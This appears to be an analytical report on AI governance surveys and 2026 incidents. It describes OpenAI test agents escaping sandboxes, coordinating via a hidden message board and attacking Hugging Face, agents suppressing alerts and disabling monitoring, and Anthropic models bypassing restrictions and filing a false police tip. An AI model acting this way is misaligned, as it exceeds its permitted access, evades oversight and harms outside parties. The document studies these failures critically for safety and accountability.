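*Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025), from the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit industry body, reports on an online survey of 300 IT and security professionals in the summer of 2025. Google paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Security teams took the lead in protecting AI at 53% of organizations. Of the respondents, 73% were neutral or not confident about their organization's ability to carry out a security strategy for AI. Because that figure includes neutral answers, it doesn't show how many lacked confidence.

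The security company Check Point published a survey of 1,042 cybersecurity and IT professionals in 2026. TechInformed reports that 44% named the security team or its chief as primarily accountable for AI security, 40% named a cross-department committee, and 36% named the head of IT. These figures total 120%, so at least one respondent in ten named more than one "primary" owner. This looks like the diffuse ownership that may have left Lilli's endpoints unchecked, though sharing the work can be sensible if somebody has the final say. The survey also found that 45% of organizations had documented AI security policies, but only 14% actively enforced and audited them.

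Few organizations seem to have practiced stopping an AI system. In the 2026 AI Pulse Poll by ISACA, a professional association for audit, risk and security workers, 12% of respondents said their organization had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly, and 56% didn't know how long it would take to halt one during a security incident.

The 12% excludes organizations that have a process but never test it, so many of the other 88% could probably stop a system if they had to. An auditor may also not know something that the operations team knows well. But the authority to stop a system is of little use if the people on duty don't know who has it or which other systems depend on that system.

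### Access controls and checks before deployment

Every year, IBM sponsors a data breach study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. The 2026 study covered 602 organizations that had suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. About one in five had a breach involving an AI model or application, and 92% of those lacked proper access controls on their AI, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). The previous year's figure was 97%, in IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025). In the 2026 study, as at the consultancies, the causes were often ordinary, such as vulnerable applications and misconfigured cloud systems.

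The 92% figure needs a comparison, because an absent control proves little if almost everyone lacks it. Across all 602 organizations, 40% used access controls on AI models and data. If the two figures refer to the same controls, a little arithmetic gives the missing comparison:

- About 126 organizations had an AI-related breach, and about 116 of them lacked the controls.
- About 361 of the 602 lacked the controls, which leaves 245 of the 476 organizations whose breaches did not involve AI, or about 51%.

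The gap between 92% and 51% is large enough to suggest that access controls help. Hindsight may exaggerate it, though, since people whose AI system has just been breached are likely to decide that its controls were not "proper".

The study doesn't show that these organizations were careless in the sense used here, because it doesn't establish whether they controlled access to their other systems. Some probably had weak controls everywhere. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a critical reading of the IBM study, notes that 53% of the organizations had not encrypted their sensitive data both in storage and in transit.

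The most encouraging figures come from the World Economic Forum, which doesn't sell security products. Its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the share of organizations with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them rose from 37% to 64% in a year. Most of the 64% reviewed their tools periodically, and the rest reviewed them once.

The rise is too large to be sampling error, but part of it may come from a change in who answered. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) drew on 321 qualified respondents, and the next edition drew on 804. Having a process also doesn't mean it works or covers every tool. McKinsey had a security squad for Lilli before the main build began, so it could presumably have answered that it had a process.

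Other surveys disagree about whether precautions are spreading.

| Precaution | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process for assessing AI tools before deployment | 37% | 64% | World Economic Forum |
| Formal, comprehensive AI policy | 28% | 38% | ISACA |
| Finished AI governance policy | 37% | 32% | IBM, as reported by Emerging Europe |
| Strict approval process for AI deployments | 45% | 38% | The same |
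| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% | The same |
| Adversarial testing | 22% | 25% | The same |

The conflict may be less serious than it looks, because IBM's study includes only organizations that have had a breach. If precautions work, organizations that adopt them will tend to drop out of that group, so IBM's figures could fall even as organizations in general improve. The figures could also fall because the study recruits different organizations each year. On balance, some evidence suggests that checks before deployment have become more common, although nobody has followed the same organizations over time to confirm it.

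### Who paid and who answered

Trend Micro, IBM, Google and Check Point all sell security products or services, and alarming results help sell them. This probably affects which questions they ask and which answers they put in the headline, though it doesn't make their numbers false. The security company TrendAI led with pressure to neglect security. The survey that Google paid for led with the finding that good governance is associated with faster adoption of AI, which Google also sells.

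The methodology section of IBM's study lists further weaknesses, which Emerging Europe also describes. Ponemon chose organizations by judgment instead of at random, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. The researchers thought their selection favored organizations with mature security programs, and they didn't test whether organizations that declined to take part differed from those that took part.

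In all these surveys, people describe their own organizations, and they could err in either direction. A security manager who wants a larger budget may stress the gaps, while an executive may count a policy that nobody follows. The questions also differ in whether they refer to a "comprehensive", "documented" or "finished" policy, and each respondent decides what qualifies. The results are still fairly close, at 38% for both TrendAI and ISACA, 32% for IBM and 45% for Check Point. Most organizations probably had no complete AI policy in early 2026, even if no single figure is very reliable.

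### Do organizations with more expertise take more care?

None of these surveys measures risk expertise independently and then compares how expert and inexpert organizations deploy AI. The World Economic Forum comes closest, with a comparison that uses respondents' ratings of their own organization's resilience to cyberattacks.

| | Highly resilient | Insufficiently resilient |
|---|---|---|
| Has the skills to meet its cybersecurity goals | 78% | 15% |
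| Involves security staff in purchasing | 76% | 53% |
| Reviews the security of AI tools periodically before deployment | 71% | 20% |
| Has no process for assessing AI tools | 10% | 55% |

In these figures, organizations with more security skill are much more careful with AI. The comparison is partly circular, because respondents who know their company checks its AI tools have a reason to rate it as resilient. But the figures don't support the idea that expertise makes organizations careless. They also allow for the puzzling cases, since one in ten of the highly resilient organizations had no process for checking AI tools.

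Even security teams sometimes adopt AI before there are rules for it. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveyed 536 practitioners and 57 security leaders in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *SANS Warns of AI Governance Gap as Use by Security Teams Surges* (2026) reports that 78% of organizations were using AI in their cybersecurity work, up from 50% a year earlier, but only half of the leaders had a formal program for governing it. Because the survey included just 57 leaders, the true share of leaders with a program could easily be 13 percentage points higher or lower. The survey also didn't compare security teams with other departments, which may be further behind.

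The evidence that organizations with strong risk expertise deploy AI carelessly therefore comes from individual cases. The surveys are consistent with expertise making carelessness rarer without eliminating it, but they can't show how much rarer, or whether expert organizations are careless for different reasons than others.

### What practitioners describe

Interviews are better suited to explaining why precautions get left out. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI products. "Responsible AI" here covers work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety, so it is broader than security. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and 28 used surveys.

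More than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave this work a lower priority than other AI development. Responsible-AI teams were severely understaffed. Model developers or product teams often set their deadlines and budgets, which left time for only superficial checks. Leaders frequently resisted people who argued for the work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Second-line staff at Credit Suisse were in a very similar position, able to raise concerns but not to make the business act on them.

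The review also found progress. Before 2022, developers often tested for bias only if someone happened to care about it or the company had suffered a public embarrassment. Later studies describe dedicated roles, regular testing and oversight committees. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought companies had begun to take AI ethics more seriously. This is stronger evidence of change than two surveys of different people, but it still rests on the practitioners' impressions.

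The agreement among 120 studies is less conclusive than it sounds. Many of them relied on interviews with people who work on responsible AI, and people in most jobs think their work deserves more staff and time. Few researchers observed the work directly, and only two of the 161 studies included controlled experiments. The studies can show that product teams' deadlines constrain safety work, but not how often a longer deadline would have changed the product.

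An approval process can itself push staff toward shadow AI, the use of AI tools without approval. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, with 32 people, mostly executives or managers, at 27 organizations that provide communications, energy, water and sewerage. All but one of the organizations reported that staff used AI tools without approval, and the exception had blocked such tools early. These organizations are heavily regulated and have established security controls, so the result is more relevant than most survey figures to why organizations with strong risk expertise still deploy AI carelessly.

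Staff mainly wanted to save time on reports, emails and research. Public tools were cheap and already on their phones, while official alternatives arrived slowly. One interviewee blamed the delay on five-year planning cycles, and others said enthusiastic executives had seemed to give permission to experiment. Even technical administrators, who were among the people best placed to know the rules, sometimes installed AI tools without approval.

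Some organizations knowingly tolerate unapproved tools. One interviewee said of such a tool that "we'll probably block it after we've given them a corporate-sanctioned version". This can be sensible. Several interviewees feared that a ban would move the activity to personal devices, where the organization couldn't see it, and McKinsey hurried to launch Lilli partly for the same reason. A slow, careful approval process can leave an organization with less control than a quick, adequate one.

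But the same interviews suggest that success had created false assurance. Staff had uploaded engineering drawings and commercially confidential material to public tools, and one organization had a privacy breach. Interviewees generally called these incidents minor, and one said the organization had "not seen enough risk" to justify drastic action. They may have been right so far, but a leak of confidential drawings can go unnoticed for years, so the lack of visible harm is weak evidence that the practice is safe.

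Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found no unapproved use of AI agents, and interviewees said that their most sensitive systems were well protected. Both findings depend on what senior staff knew. If administrators installed tools without asking, their managers might not have known about all of them.

Individual programmers can also know about a precaution and not use it. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional developers about security, then watched 14 of them complete a programming task with an AI assistant. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first request to the assistant, though the interview had just covered it. Only two noticed security flaws that the task description had not pointed out. One saw that the AI's code took a user's identity from the incoming request, so anyone could have edited anyone else's profile. The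 other asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained.

Some developers had described the relevant dangers minutes earlier, so knowing about them was not enough. The assistants produced working code, and the developers tended to leave security checks until review. One interviewee also blamed executives for "pushing it too much without understanding the problems and vulnerabilities". If this account is correct, a security check built into the tool would help more than another training course.

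The study is too small to support much more than that. Two successes out of 14 are compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 43%. The developers knew that nobody would use the code, and one said he wouldn't have accepted it in his real job. The study had no group working without AI, so the assistant may not have caused the oversight. Bappy and colleagues report that experience did not predict who found the flaws, but with only two successes they were unlikely to detect a difference. None of the developers had more than five years' experience, so the study is especially weak evidence about experts.

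### When governance and adoption go together

In the Cloud Security Alliance's results, 46% of organizations with comprehensive AI policies reported early adoption of AI agents, compared with 25% of those with partial guidelines and 12% of those still writing their policies. These results seem to contradict the explanation from production pressure, which implies that care slows organizations down. If that were the main effect of caution, the most cautious organizations should have adopted less AI.

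Good governance could plausibly speed up adoption, so time spent on security is not necessarily lost. A team that knows which data it may use and who will approve its project can start sooner than one that has to negotiate every point. Clear rules may also make executives more willing to approve ambitious uses.

The correlation has other explanations, though. An organization may write a comprehensive policy because it has started using agents. Larger, richer organizations could also be more likely both to have a policy and to use agents. Suppose half of all organizations are large, 70% of the large ones have a comprehensive policy and 50% use agents, while 20% of the small ones have a policy and 10% use agents. Even if policies have no effect on adoption, 41% of organizations with a policy will use agents, compared with 21% of those without. This 20-point gap is close to the 21-point gap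 in the survey, where the figures were 46% and 25%.

Having a policy is also a poor measure of care, judging by Check Point's 14% enforcement figure. The Australian edition of the TrendAI release, *Organisations overlook AI risk as governance fails to keep up* (2026), reports that 64% of organizations there had comprehensive policies, compared with 38% globally. But Australian respondents also reported more pressure. Some 19% had extreme concerns that were overridden, compared with about 14% worldwide, and 68% said AI was moving faster than they could secure it, compared with 57%. Perhaps organizations with policies are better at recognizing when someone breaks them.

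Counting adoption also leaves out the projects that organizations stopped. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) used a literature review, an incident database and a survey of practitioners to study why organizations abandon AI systems. It found many reasons besides ethics, including cost, poor data and a lack of support from leaders. A careful organization might launch many agents and cancel several dangerous ones, but a survey of adoption would record only the launches.

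Organizations with stronger governance can also move faster, even if governance slows a given project. A company with excellent AI governance may adopt AI quickly overall, while one of its teams is tempted to skip a security review to meet Friday's deadline. The Cloud Security Alliance compared organizations, so its results provide little evidence about that temptation.

A better test would follow the same organizations for several years, as the study of bank risk departments did. It would record how long AI projects took and how many serious incidents they caused, before and after each organization strengthened its reviews. If incidents fell and projects took no longer, the conflict between speed and care would be much weaker than most interviewees believe.

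## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026

Surveys can't settle whether expertise prevents careless deployment. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is a more demanding test because it employs specialists in security, AI safety and alignment (getting AI models to do what their developers intend). In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that staff had seen warning signs since late May and that the company had monitoring systems it did not run on these tests.

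The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release drove most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, played a smaller part. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hugging Face said the intruders had reached five customer datasets (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

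### What staff knew, from May to July

OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes. It meant to keep many of them off the internet and unable to contact one another, but agents in different sandboxes used the same internal service to install software. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other on that service, and the notes grew into a message board. By May 26, some agents had also reached the internet without permission. The table shows the warnings as OpenAI described them in its August 26 technical report.

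| Date | Who noticed | What they knew | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent had used the message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| June 27 | On-call staff, after a security alert | Agents in an ExploitGym test were using the message board and moving through the network | The staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
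| July 5 | Incident responders and their leaders, after an outage | There had been a serious break-in to the shared service, but the leaders did not know about the message board | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 17 | OpenAI, from Hugging Face's public announcement the day before | Somebody had attacked Hugging Face | Asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
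| July 19 | Security staff, after another alert | There was unusual activity on the shared service, which they traced to ExploitGym | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert |
| July 20 | The same investigation | OpenAI's own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face, and told the public the next day |

By June 27, the on-call staff had correctly worked out that agents were using the service as a message board. Eight days later, on July 5, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know that the board existed or why the agents' messages mattered, according to OpenAI. OpenAI has not explained why the finding didn't reach them, but it does not suggest that anyone hid it, so this looks like structural secrecy.

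The missing information probably affected the repair. Leaders who knew only about a break-in had reason to think that fixing the service would solve the problem. Staff blocked the route the agents had used, revoked the agents' passwords and rebuilt the service, which also happened to erase the message board. But the research model had been trained while the board and internet access were available, and the repair did not change what it had learned. On July 8, one day after testing resumed, agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

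The decision on June 27 is harder to explain, because the people who made it knew about the board. OpenAI hasn't published their reasons. Like the routine signals Vaughan found at NASA, the alert may have seemed unremarkable in a test that asks agents to hack software. But a single judgment by on-call staff is only weak evidence that deviance had become normal at OpenAI. The staff may simply have underestimated what the agents could do next.

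The team that saw the agents' behavior in late May may not have had anywhere to report it. Alignment researchers usually handle strange behavior by a model, while security staff handle forbidden internet access. OpenAI later wrote that such behavior does not always fit its traditional categories of safety or security incident, and that responding to it can take several specialist teams. This suggests that responsibility was spread across teams, although OpenAI has not said which team saw the activity or whom it told.

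OpenAI's first public statement did not mention any of these warnings. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident" and said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the July 19 alert, but KQED notes that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion by itself days before OpenAI made the connection. OpenAI published the full timeline in August. It admitted a mistake in a blog post, writing that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, but in the technical report it wrote that they "could have", acknowledging only a missed opportunity.

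### Safeguards that ran elsewhere

OpenAI had a good reason to switch off some safeguards when testing hacking ability. Its products include software that blocks dangerous hacking requests, and the test would be useless if that software blocked the questions. The company needs such tests to decide which protections a model should have before release.

The same reason does not apply to monitoring, because a monitor that only alerts staff doesn't prevent a model from showing what it can do. OpenAI already had AI systems that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and flag signs of misconduct. These monitors covered many of its most advanced training runs and a large majority of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the ExploitGym tests. Monitoring those tests would have taken computing power and somebody's attention.

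This is careless deployment, because OpenAI already used the precaution on other work. It supervised most agents writing code for employees more closely than agents it had asked to hack. The omission may have had less to do with any decision about ExploitGym than with how the monitoring developed. OpenAI says it had concentrated on internal coding, and perhaps nobody had the job of extending the monitoring to research tests.

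Customers' agents also receive standing instructions to stay within bounds. After the incident, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and surrounding software from its products, and found that the models' tendency to attack outside systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. The experiments were preliminary, and even a fall that large might not have prevented the attack. One-hundredth of the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face is still seven, and any of them could have shared a successful method with the rest. But agents drew each other into the attack, so it might never have started with so few.

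OpenAI also says that its current monitor would have detected the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI refined its monitoring methods using what it learned from this incident, so the result is a poor guide to how well the earlier version would have worked. A page also helps only if someone acts on it. On-call staff received an alert on June 27, two weeks before the breach, and let the test continue.

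### Was OpenAI in a hurry?

OpenAI resumed testing the day after it finished its repairs, which suggests it wanted the results soon. In *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wells (2026) reports that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, blames an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. But Bonta is suing the company, and OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline or an argument over whether to wait in either of its August accounts.

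In July, the company acknowledged a conflict between security and speed, saying that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity". That it accepted slower research in July is weak evidence about its priorities in June, since almost any company would have slowed down after a public disaster.

The tests were also part of OpenAI's safety work, which makes it harder to blame commercial pressure alone. Stopping ExploitGym would have delayed a safety test rather than a product launch, such as McKinsey's hurried launch of Lilli. People may find it harder to see a project as dangerous when its purpose is safety, though nothing OpenAI has published shows that its staff reasoned this way.

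### What the outside investigators could examine

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organization that studies dangerous behavior in AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI invited them to investigate how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. They spent six days at its offices over three visits and received more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, along with about 1,300 full records of individual agents at work.

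Their investigation was not about the people at OpenAI. The company set its dates as June 26 to July 13, which excluded the late May sighting and the response to the July 19 alert. The June 27 alert fell within those dates, but nearly all the records the investigators read came from July 7 or later. Four subjects were outside their scope:

- the earlier incidents during training
- the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems
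- the way OpenAI investigated the incident
- the changes OpenAI planned to make

The terms also let OpenAI remove any information from the text that was not already public, although Wijk and colleagues stated that, apart from the cases they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They stand by their findings, but wrote that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators and that this had affected some of their editing decisions.

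The public therefore depends on OpenAI's own account of who received each warning and how they responded. Nobody has published interviews with its staff like those that informed the *Challenger* and Archegos reports. One commenter on the copy of the investigation on the forum LessWrong wanted AI companies to give neutral investigators the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have, and suggested the law might have to require it. METR has also called for independent investigations of root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

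### New rules for stopping

After the attack, OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and much of its other work. By July 25, it had shut down the research model and others derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the latest models it intended to release. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and said the work had significantly delayed its research.

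The pause shows that OpenAI's leaders had the authority to order a stop and were willing to use it once they understood the danger. The difficulty was getting the right information to someone who would act on it. The company has since begun writing clearer rules on which behavior staff must report, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The rule on restarts matters because in July the company restarted its tests while its leaders didn't know about the message board.

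The most specific reform is a 30-minute rule. The most severe monitor alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Unlike at Thiokol, the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to continue.

The rule would also have changed what OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide on June 27. They found that the alert was real, then judged that the test could go on anyway. Under the new rule, a real alert of the highest severity requires a pause, so nobody has to predict what the agents will do next. But the rule might not have applied. OpenAI has tied it to the monitors that read a model's reasoning, and the June 27 alert came from an ordinary security tool. Somebody would also have had to classify the agents' activity as severe.

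A 30-minute response time looks short enough to make a difference. At Hugging Face, the agents took almost 13 hours to get from running commands on one part of a machine to controlling several groups of machines. On July 19, OpenAI took about five and a half hours to begin stopping its tests. The company also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so detection and response together could take up to an hour. In August, it was still building tools to end a test automatically if nobody answers.

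These reforms depend on monitors that agents cannot switch off. Boone (2026) writes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that, according to California, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

Before July, OpenAI already had a policy that required it to temporarily halt development of any model that reached a certain level of risk. Fortune (2026) reported that outside safety experts thought the models might have reached that level. The policy depends on how dangerous a model's abilities are, and the attack was some of the best evidence of those abilities. A rule triggered by unexplained behavior is more likely to take effect before any harm occurs.

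### A new danger or a known one

OpenAI describes the attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorization. It had tested the sandbox beforehand, but the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. One of the three outside investigators, an AI risk expert whose help OpenAI had requested, wrote an essay called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. On this view, the attack was an epistemic accident, like the one at Aloha Airlines.

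There is also considerable evidence that OpenAI had reason to expect trouble. In May 2026, METR published a report on 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some incidents, the agents escaped from sandboxes. OpenAI was one of four companies that contributed models and information to the report. It had also studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend, for about a decade. The agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on the test.

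The makers of ExploitGym had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A little arithmetic shows how strong the connection was. If agents discussed *N* tasks, they discussed 0.93*N* of the 198 unsolved tasks and 0.07*N* of the other 700, so an unsolved task was

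(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up. Removing the unsolved tasks would have taken away much of the agents' reason to cheat. It would also have removed the questions most likely to reveal a new ability, so OpenAI had a sensible reason to keep them. But that choice made monitoring more important.

Some of the missing precautions were ordinary. OpenAI gave many agents the same password for the internal service, and stopped doing so only after the July 5 incident. The rebuilt service still accepted some requests without authentication, as McKinsey's Lilli had. OpenAI concluded that basic measures such as strong authentication and limited permissions were as important as ever. Better passwords might not have stopped agents that could find unknown flaws, but would have left the agents fewer easy ways to communicate.

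In early May, OpenAI could reasonably have failed to predict that agents in separate sandboxes would build a message board, so the first escape was closer to an honest surprise. That month, agents also used other people's exposed passwords to get into Hugging Face accounts, although OpenAI has not said whether anyone noticed at the time. By June 27, its staff had found a message board. When OpenAI restarted the tests on July 7, it could not have known that the agents would attack Hugging Face in particular, but people in the company knew enough to expect the agents to look for each other and for the internet again. Restarting the tests without monitors was therefore careless, even if nobody involved had all the information.

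### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, arguing in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight, after assuring the public that it kept such tests under strict control. No court has ruled on these allegations.

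Bonta accuses OpenAI of having "ignored or missed" the signs that its agents had escaped. If OpenAI ignored them, it either weighed them and went ahead, as an amoral calculator would, or had stopped seeing them as warnings. If it missed them, it may have had careful people who never received them. OpenAI's timeline contains some evidence for both, since the on-call staff knew about the message board but the leaders did not. The lawsuit could reveal more about June 27 than the outside investigation did, because each side can usually demand documents and question witnesses.

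According to Xinhua, the complaint also states that OpenAI acknowledged to state investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If most of the 80-plus incidents happened before July, they would greatly weaken the claim that nobody could have expected the attack. They would matter much less if OpenAI found them afterward by searching old records, or if most were trivial.

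California wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total at most $400,000, though it could count them differently. The court orders would probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. Boone reports that Pusateri also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. The first reply may be a fair objection to suing only one company, but it's a weak answer to the charge that OpenAI could have foreseen the problem, because OpenAI had more reason to expect it if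 every major laboratory had identified it before July.

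## Anthropic's tests that acted on real websites, 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI models had acted on real websites in ways it had not intended. In one case, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic makes the Claude models and, like OpenAI, employs many researchers who study AI safety. In July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began reviewing records of its own tests, and it found most of the cases that way.

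### What the October report describes

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four kinds:

- running commands on an outside server by using a basic flaw in its software
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or a digital pass
- using link-shortening services to avoid a limit on one of Claude's own tools

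The cases Anthropic described in detail came from tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms, and were unrelated to hacking, according to a Korean summary by Park (2026), *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*. Anthropic calls most of this behavior "persistence", meaning that a model works around an obstacle instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task as instructed. For example, when a practice form would not open, a model filled in the real one.

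Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic did not name the organizations, partly because they asked it not to, but the State Department identified itself. An official told Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*) that one of Anthropic's models had submitted one visa application through the department's public form in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them.

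Anthropic had a reason to connect these tests to the live internet. Many are public benchmarks written by outside researchers, and some require a model to find obscure facts online, which is hard to imitate offline. AI companies normally run such benchmarks on the real web, and a company that runs them offline can't compare its scores with theirs.

Anthropic also runs each task hundreds or thousands of times, because a model does it slightly differently each time. This reveals rare behavior, but on the live web each rare action affects somebody's website. If a model wrongly submits a form once in 1,000 attempts on average, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of causing at least one real submission, and 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance.

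### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it "may have information regarding this case" and recalled seeing someone nearby who matched the description. According to WADK's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

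Whoever wrote those instructions had clearly thought about the harm a model could do on a real website. But a list of forbidden actions is a weak safeguard on randomly chosen pages, because nobody can foresee what each form is for. Software that blocked the model from submitting any form would not have depended on the list or the model's judgment.

The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic found it on September 28 and told the police on October 7. They called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The delay lasted 81 days, and Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72. Slow detection was therefore a much bigger problem than slow reporting, although nine days is still a long time to wait before telling the police about false evidence.

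Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far "had minimal real-world impact". The known outcomes in Philadelphia and at the State Department support this. But the harm in Philadelphia was small partly because the police had their own precautions. They say staff check every tip before passing it to investigators, and they have not explained why this one went to spam. A harmless outcome is poor evidence that the practice was safe, just as it was when Shuttle flights returned safely with burned O-rings.

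The federal government took the cases more seriously. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force described "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" and told all AI companies they must disclose such incidents immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies, and Curi and colleagues note that the force specified no penalties. In Philadelphia, a duty to report immediately would have brought the report forward by at most nine days, because a company can't report an incident before finding it.

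### Searching the records

Anthropic's searches grew wider between July and October.

| When | What Anthropic searched | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| July | About 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests that might have had internet access | Three break-ins at outside organizations |
| August | Test records that the first search had missed | A fourth break-in, from January |
| By September 9 | About 481 million records, including many other kinds of tests and training | The same four break-ins, and nothing else as serious |
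| By October 9 | Records of less serious behavior, including in tests with deliberate internet access | The four kinds of cases in the October report |

The July search followed OpenAI's disclosure, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout*. Anthropic published the results on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's first public statement. To move that quickly, it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records, and the agent overlooked some of them. Staff discovered the gap, which had hidden a break-in, while gathering material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

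In the largest search, a first scan picked out 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, about 2% of the total, and Claude reviewed them. The search found all four known break-ins again, which is encouraging, but four cases are too few to show that it is reliable. A method that catches only 47% of break-ins would still find all four about 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence the result only rules out catch rates below about 47%. Claude might also have the same blind spots as the models it was reviewing, and excuse a shortcut that it would have taken itself.

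The results also depended on how serious an incident had to be for Anthropic to count it. On September 9, the company could truthfully write that it had found nothing else as serious as the four break-ins. The false tip was almost two months old by then, but Anthropic discovered it only later that month, apparently after it began looking for milder behavior.

### Who was responsible for the tests

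An outside company, Irregular, built the environments where all four break-ins happened. Tarre (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* that Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but that a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The models then treated real organizations' systems as part of the exercise.

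This was careless deployment because Anthropic meant to keep such tests offline but did not make sure that these were. Trying to open an ordinary web page from inside the test would have revealed the mistake. This may be another case of diffuse ownership, with each company assuming the other had checked.

Anthropic accepted more blame than Amazon, which attributed its December outage to "user error". Anthropic described "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues", according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. The two alignment issues were the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Separating the security failure from the alignment issues matters for the remedy, because closing the connection would not have changed how the models behaved once they were online.

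Responsibility for the tests in the October report is less clear. Outside researchers wrote many of the tasks, and Anthropic chose to run them on the live web. The people who ran the websites had no say. According to Park, Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some failures if the tasks had stated which websites a model could use and what it could do there. A benchmark's author may expect whoever runs the test to set those limits, but a company that changes the task makes its scores harder to compare.

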